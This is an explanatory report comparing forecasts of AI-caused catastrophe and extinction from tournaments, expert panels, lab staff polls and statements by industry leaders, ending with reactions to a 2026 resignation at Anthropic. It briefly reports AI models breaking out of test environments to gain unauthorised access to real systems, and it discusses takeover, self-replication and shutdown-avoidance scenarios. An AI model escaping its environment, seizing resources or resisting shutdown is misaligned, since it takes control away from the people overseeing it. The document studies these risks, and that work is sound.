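In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, gave a median of 0.38%. Both groups had months to debate the same precisely worded question, so a difference in wording cannot explain the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament, has since studied why the groups disagree and how well each predicted the next few years. In mid-2026, experts and superforecasters on FRI's monthly AI panel roughly agreed that an AI-driven disaster of moderate size was more likely than not by 2050.

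### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The full expert sample combined published AI researchers from leading companies and universities with people who studied existential risk at think tanks, so it doesn't represent either safety researchers or ML researchers in general.

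Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides.

FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so it offered prizes for persuasive explanations and used a method called reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Forecasters gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. More accurate predictions of the others' answers earned higher scores.

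An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000. Neither definition covers permanent disempowerment. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
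| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People often confuse these figures with the tournament's estimates for all dangers combined. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, remembered the AI extinction figures as 6% and 1%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* lists those numbers as the medians for extinction from any cause.

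Individual estimates varied far more than the medians suggest. One participant later reported having put AI extinction at 22%, while another recalled a team-mate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%.

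That pattern is weak evidence that the lower figures are right. The best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have discussed forecasts together a lot. Someone who knew their opinions well would score highly even if the opinions were wrong.

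### What months of argument changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since no outcome could prove them embarrassingly wrong for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

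That explanation is plausible, but the evidence also fits another. An unbiased person who expects the danger to begin when AI surpasses human abilities would give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The sceptics' long-range forecasts would also take just as long to check.

Some participants blamed the format. They discussed dozens of questions in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. Another had wanted calls to explore the disagreements. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). A different set of AI experts might have given a different median.

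A survey after the tournament showed how much the gap depended on dates. Participants estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AGI arrived by 2070, with AGI defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, six times with it, and little more than twice with the later deadline. Many superforecasters apparently doubted that the danger would come quickly more than they doubted that it was real.

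### Bringing the two sides together

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study to address the complaint that participants had not engaged with each other properly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. They matched the sceptics with 11 concerned participants whom they expected to answer above 10%, mostly safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested many of the concerned participants.

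The two sides spent eight weeks reading, writing and holding one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe more narrowly than most safety researchers do, counting only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

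| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Every concerned participant's final estimate was higher than every sceptic's. FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. The two groups' estimates converged slightly, but little of this was due to argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which the definition of existential catastrophe excluded.

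Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other side used, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics stressed that many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, that people in remote places would be hard to kill, and that the case for doom rested on theory. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, developers would have to solve a hard technical problem and be careful when competition rewarded haste.

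The participants also searched for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long term. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

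Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview, the sceptics gave such a finding on the METR question about a 1% chance, and it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from roughly 0.1% to 1%.

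The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045.

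The thousand-year question covered a longer period and more outcomes, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, so the answers can't show whether the two groups disagree only about timing. Changing the severity alone does not close the gap, since the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were still 1% and 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to more general views about the world. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point is a claim about AI that an experiment could easily test before 2030.

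### Which group predicted better

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than AI experts. Across three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, while the experts' median forecast had been 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035.

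The other questions complicate this apparent reason to trust the experts about extinction. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts made the larger errors. They predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

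Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. A person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, from AI or anything else.

If superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, they should probably expect powerful AI sooner and raise their risk estimates accordingly. They may have done some of this already. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the institute's current panel raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. But expecting AGI sooner would not by itself raise the superforecasters' risk estimates to the experts' level. In 2022, they put the chance of extinction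 by 2100 at only 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

The other steps, such as whether advanced AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it, have no comparable test. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, usually about politics or economics.

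If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will do little to show which group is right. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, a ratio of about 1.003, so an observer who had trusted both groups equally would still trust them almost equally. If there is still no catastrophe by 2050, the ratio will be about 1.04. A good short-term record is a reason to take someone's judgement seriously, but it is weak evidence of which of two small long-term probabilities is closer to the truth.

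### The current panel

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys its members every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP has 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at frontier labs. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

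In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public (FRI, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by that date. They most often expected it to arise from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

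FRI also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of living people within five years. The experts gave estimates conditional on how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
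|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If the rapid scenario is 25% likely and the slow one 75%, these medians give an overall risk of 4% by 2100. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all the risk of a catastrophe this large to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress.

The LEAP experts' 10% assumes rapid progress, yet it is lower than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for almost the same event by 2100 without that assumption. Experts may have become less worried, but the change of panel is a simpler explanation, because LEAP includes economists and many other people who don't specialise in existential risk.

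The panel offers little evidence about frontier lab staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth survey combines all the experts' answers. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy professionals in the panel's first surveys. But "industry" is broader than the frontier labs, and those surveys mainly concerned AI's progress and adoption. Lab staff could agree with economists about AI capabilities and still give a different probability of catastrophe.

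### Agreement on moderate harm

LEAP's experts and superforecasters agree on moderate harms, while those in the 2022 tournament disagreed sharply about extinction. The two panels were four years apart, and FRI's summary of LEAP's ninth survey gives only the experts' medians for the largest catastrophe and includes no question about extinction. If the groups still disagree about extinction as they did in 2022, it matters at what death toll, between 50 and 8 billion, their forecasts start to diverge.

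The tournament medians suggest that the experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause mass death at all, and less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' median probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was 7.9 times as high. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. The results are fairly close, at about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

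A forecaster can expect a moderate disaster, such as one caused by faulty software in a power grid, without believing that AI will ever have goals of its own. Mass death requires either far more powerful AI or a long failure to respond, and some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A smaller disaster could therefore leave the two sides as far apart as before, because worried people could take it as proof of the danger while sceptics could point to the rules that followed.

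The difference in probabilities may also matter less for policy than its size suggests. When tournament participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. In the follow-up study, one sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

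## Polls inside AI organisations and figures from their leaders before September 2026

Before September 2026, most of the direct evidence about what people inside AI companies believed came from two small staff polls, an informal poll of unnamed researchers, and executives' public remarks. Only one of the staff polls asked for a probability, and it took place at a start-up, not a frontier lab. The executives who gave figures rarely defined the outcome or specified a time frame.

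### How DeepMind's alignment team answered the arguments for doom

In June 2022, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to kill everyone. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team then rated how far they agreed with each one. Victoria Krakovna published the anonymous ratings that August in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). She warned that the ratings did not represent DeepMind as a whole or its wider community of safety researchers.

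The eight largely agreed that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal does not reliably give it that goal. They disagreed most with claims about what survival would take. Yudkowsky thinks someone must carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The eight thought the most dangerous period could end without one dramatic move by a small group.

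They were split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI. One person thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that an agreement among Western AI labs was feasible and might provide enough time.

These ratings are not estimates of p(doom). Krakovna found that people often agreed with an argument but not with what it implied about the size of the risk. For example, one respondent mostly agreed that people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's output, but called the point misleading because developers hope to build an oversight process that is smarter than the AI it checks.

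Estimates also depend on how the arguments combine. Suppose someone is 80% sure of each of five independent claims. If doom requires all five to be true, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any one of them is enough, the probability is above 99.9%.

In a later review of the post, Krakovna guessed that the team's views had stayed about the same or moved somewhat towards disagreeing with Yudkowsky, though she had not repeated the poll. She had become more optimistic about global cooperation. She had hoped other groups would run the same survey. A few people asked for the template, but apparently no other group ran the survey.

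### Conjecture's staff survey

Conjecture is a London start-up founded in 2022 to work on AI alignment. In April 2023, its employee Maris Sala asked colleagues for two probabilities, and 23 people replied. Conjecture (2023) published the results in May without saying how many staff it had, so the response rate is unknown.

Respondents first estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 70% and the mean 59%. They then estimated the chance of the same outcomes from AI by any route, including deliberate misuse, and the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody gave less than 10% on either question. Unusually for such surveys, a few low answers pulled the mean below the median.

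Later in 2023, AI Impacts asked general ML researchers almost identical questions, and their medians were 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general. The wording therefore cannot explain why Conjecture's medians were 7 and 16 times as high. The difference more likely reflects who worked there, since people who think AI will probably go well have little reason to join a small company set up to prevent disaster. The only comparable group is the five MIRI staff in the 2021 survey, who averaged 80% on misalignment.

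Respondents complained most that neither question had a time limit. Sala suspected that most people had been thinking of roughly this century. A deadline of 2100 might not have changed much, because none of the 18 people who gave a date for AGI had a middle estimate later than 2035. The staff had seen a public forecast of 2031 on Metaculus, a forecasting site, so their dates are not fully independent.

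The estimates also reflected the safety work that Conjecture and others were doing, and Sala expected they would have been higher without it.

### The unnamed lab researchers in Gladstone's report

The US State Department commissioned a report on AI and national security from Gladstone AI, an American company, which spent thirteen months on it. The report's executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes conversations with more than 200 people in government, cloud computing, AI safety and the frontier labs. The summary contains no probabilities, but journalists soon reported some from the full report.

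Gladstone asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (Matt Egan, CNN, 2024). Gladstone's report noted that these estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

Edouard Harris, one of the report's three authors, worded the question differently in a social media thread, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) reproduced in *On the Gladstone Report*. Harris wrote that in December, Gladstone had "quietly polled a handful of frontier AI researchers" about the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. So the range came from a handful of people, not the 200 or more Gladstone consulted.

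The two wordings could produce very different answers. In CNN's version, the incident has to happen in 2024, whereas in Harris's the world only has to take a wrong turn that year, and the disaster could follow much later. A researcher who expected companies to make a fatal mistake in 2024 that would kill people in 2030 should give a high answer to Harris's question and a low one to CNN's.

If the figures did describe a yearly risk of disaster, a 4% risk repeated every year would come to about 34% over a decade, and a 20% risk to about 89%. No known AI incident of that kind happened in 2024, but this hardly discredits the researchers, since even the most worried of them thought there was an 80% chance that the year would pass without one. On Harris's version, nobody can yet check whether the answers were right.

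How severe the outcome must be is just as unclear. Harris and his co-authors define catastrophic risks as ones "up to and including" human extinction, but they set no lower limit. Mowshowitz thought a 4 to 20% chance of an existential catastrophe in a single year would be "crazy high". If the threshold were something like 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, though, his own estimate would have been near the low end of that range.

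These researchers were also probably not typical of their colleagues. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for frontier researchers who doubted their employers were on course to avoid catastrophe. People without such doubts had less reason to talk to Gladstone. The report is good evidence that some lab staff were more worried in private than their companies were in public, but it is poor evidence of how many staff felt that way.

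### What leaders and senior staff have said

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaigning non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement gives no probability, so signing it does not imply a high p(doom).

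Some of these people have been more specific elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected many of their remarks in a 2025 comparison of AI companies. The table lists the main statements and each speaker's role at the time.

| Speaker | Occasion | Probability | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Interview with Alexander Kruel, 2011 | Perhaps 5%, perhaps 50% | Human extinction from badly made AI | Within about a year of human-level AI |
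| Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator | Public talk, 2015 | "Probably, most likely" | "The end of the world" | None |
| Jan Leike, co-head of OpenAI's superalignment team | Post announcing the team, July 2023 | None given | Disempowerment or extinction | None |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Remark to US senators, September 2023 | "Above zero" | AI "will kill us all" | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 | Session with METR, 2024 | Over 50%, or 10–20% allowing for others' views | The existential threat from AI | None |
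| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI governance researcher | New York Times interview, June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Summit in Saudi Arabia, October 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Lex Fridman's podcast, July 2025 | No figure, but above zero | "p(doom)", undefined | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Axios summit, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

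Legg's statement is the oldest and the only one with a time limit. His figure was also conditional, because Kruel asked a conditional question. Legg thought nobody had a good estimate. According to AI Impacts, most of Kruel's interviewees apparently considered extinction implausible.

Amodei gave his 25% on stage after an interviewer asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines the term as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's own phrase is much vaguer. It could include a permanent dictatorship, or an engineered pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people without ending civilisation. His estimate of the chance of extinction might therefore be close to 25% or far below it. In January 2026, he published a long essay warning of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI unless people act quickly and sensibly, and Axios' *Behind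 the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as calling the danger "real".

Amodei was not giving a company position. In 2023, his co-founder Chris Olah declined to give an official Anthropic probability and wrote that opinions inside the company ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic.

Musk's two statements are compatible, since 15% is above zero, but they describe different events. He has also said that "Long-term, AI's gonna be in charge", because he finds it hard to imagine people controlling something vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. On that view, humans will almost certainly lose control if AI becomes that intelligent, so his 10 to 20% must leave out futures in which AI runs the world and treats people well. His p(doom) would be much higher if it counted every permanent loss of human control as doom.

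Altman gives no percentage in any of the statements that the Future of Life Institute collected, and his tone has changed. In 2015, just before he co-founded OpenAI, he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Taken literally, that means a probability above 50%, but he also joked that there would be great companies in the meantime. In early 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", but in November of that year OpenAI said it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic.

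Hassabis declined to give Fridman a number because he thought it would suggest a precision that nobody has. His comparison of the seriousness of AI risk with that of climate change was about how governments should respond, not how likely a catastrophe is. Leike and his co-author Ilya Sutskever wrote that nobody had a way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI and stop it going rogue, but they gave no odds.

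Kokotajlo's 70% is the highest figure in the table. He resigned from OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He gave the interview as he and other current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter calling for whistleblower protections. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. Their willingness to give up their jobs shows that they took the concern seriously, but people who leave for this reason are likely to be among the most worried.

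### Executives and researchers who see less danger

Other leaders have dismissed the question or pointed to different risks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called worries about an existential threat "complete B.S." in October 2024. He said there should be at least the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about superintelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that year that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company controlling very powerful AI. He did not rule out deception by AI systems, but described it as a longer-term, theoretical risk.

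Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI was humanity losing control of it at some point, but at a summit in Paris in 2025 he said the biggest risk could be missing out.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He works on the problem because he still finds that outcome plausible enough to justify a great deal of effort.

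Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, so it is hard to tell how worried he is. The Future of Life Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval. Peng Zhang, the head of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, gave no probability either, but he did sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

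### How lists of p(doom) figures mislead

Many websites and news articles now collect these figures. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* warns that the outcomes differ from one prediction to another, but readers who skip to the numbers can easily miss this. In its September 2026 explainer, Axios listed Hinton's 10 to 20% chance of human extinction alongside Musk's "as high as 20%" chance of AI going bad and Amodei's 25% chance of things going really, really badly. Amodei's figure may be the highest because he had the widest range of outcomes in mind, rather than because he was the most worried.

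The ranking also depends on which of Hinton's figures the compiler picks. Egan reported in March 2024 that Hinton saw a 10% chance of extinction within three decades. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead quotes his personal estimate of over 50%. He appears less worried than Amodei if the compiler uses the first figure, and at least twice as worried if the compiler uses the second.

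Some entries contain no estimate by the person listed. AI Opinions' *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* lists Altman as thinking extinction "very unlikely". The site's editors label this as their own estimate, and the only evidence they quote is the 2023 extinction statement, which doesn't mention likelihood. An editor relying on his 2015 remark could just as easily have listed him as thinking it likely.

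A source can also attribute one person's estimate to a group. The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes an "up to a 70% chance" of catastrophic or extinction-level harm to a group of current and former OpenAI staff. The 70% was Kokotajlo's own estimate, and the open letter the group signed contains no probability. Anyone relying on the entry would conclude that several OpenAI insiders had agreed on a range of up to 70%.

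Survey results can also mislead. The book's website opens with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. AI Opinions uses the 2023 survey and reports its 5% median, again under the label "very unlikely". Both results are real, but they would leave readers with opposite impressions of whether AI researchers are alarmed. Egan's article cites a survey in which 42% of chief executives said AI had the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. The 42% is the share of executives who gave that answer, but it could be misread as the probability of catastrophe.

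Even a list of accurate, comparable figures would not show what the field believes, because people choose whether to publish a number. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 80 put the risk at 2% and 20 put it at 40%. If four of the first group and ten of the second publish their figures, the mean of the published figures will be 29%, although the mean for all 100 is under 10%. The published median will be 40% instead of 2%.

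Real lists probably lean towards high estimates. A person who sees no serious danger has little reason to work out a probability, and is more likely to make a remark like LeCun's about house cats. Journalists also have more reason to report a 70% than a 1%. But nobody has measured the size of this effect. The discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results* raised the opposite possibility, that people with high estimates were less willing to publish them.

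The two effects may apply to different kinds of list. Michael Aird's database mostly contained estimates that researchers wrote down before 2021, when a high figure was more likely to embarrass them. He also noted which entries covered only part of the risk. For instance, his comparison with the 2021 results noted that Shah's estimate covered only AI systems working against humans and Christiano's only one type of alignment failure. Most later lists draw on interviews and podcasts from after the release of GPT-4, when a high number had become a good way to get attention, and few include notes like Aird's.

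## The September 2026 resignation at Anthropic and the figures that followed

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Other current and former lab staff then gave figures as high as 70%, over different periods and on different assumptions.

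### What Coxon claimed

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from huge amounts of text. He spent four months of that time at Anthropic, not three years as a Fortune headline stated, and most of the rest at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which he accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence that can improve itself. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed they needed to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful.

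Coxon gave no probability when he described his colleagues' beliefs. A person who puts the risk at 1% and a person who puts it at 60% can both sincerely believe that AI "could" kill everyone. Coxon added that senior people tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus rejected the prediction but valued the thread's account of what colleagues believed. In Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he wrote that Coxon was in a position to know what many people at the two companies were thinking, though presumably not all of them.

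Coxon was more measured in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. On CNN, he said that today's models scared him less than the prospect of using AI to make AI more intelligent.

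Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had issued much the same warning before but received far less attention. Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views within days. One likely reason for the attention is that the public had just seen AI systems get out of control on a small scale. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

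### What Hubinger's 10% covers

Hubinger replied within 90 minutes of Coxon's post about the end of the decade. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave his own estimate. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low. According to a brief by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, his real concern was superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement.

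Hubinger's figure is a minimum, covers only extinction, and has a deadline of around September 2036. Journalists soon reported it inaccurately. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "above 10%" to 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk reported a more than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, only about 4 of those 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s might assign even less of the risk to that period.

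The 2022 forecasting tournament offers a better comparison for Hubinger's figure than the survey Nolan used. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, and Hubinger's minimum for a single decade is more than three times as high. Nolan compared his figure with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher put the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at 10%, and called the two close. They look close only because the survey question was much broader, since it included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.

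The same post doesn't show whether Hubinger has become more or less worried over the years. Someone who thought AI had an 80% chance of eventually killing everyone, but only a 15% chance of doing so before 2036, could have written the same thing. Even if he had given a much higher estimate with no deadline in an earlier year, the lower number now would not by itself show that he had become less worried, because the two estimates would cover different periods.

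### How colleagues responded

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a longer account in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He gave no percentage. In his view, the companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win. He wrote that the plan, to the extent there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Marks had also signed the July statement in which lab staff asked for ways to slow automated AI research.

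Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. His job at Google DeepMind had been to work out how to prevent that.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but he found the pace of development terrifying and thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

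These posts do not show how many staff agreed. Zeteo collected posts from people who were warning about AI, and an employee who thought Coxon was exaggerating had little to gain from arguing with him in front of millions of people. The most prominent public rejections came from outside the frontier labs. Marcus told Business Insider that he saw cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The Pentagon's rejection is hard to treat as an independent assessment because the Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models.

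### Four more estimates

On 29 September, Reuters reported on video interviews that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, had recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The Jerusalem Post's version of the report, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave no number and said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead.

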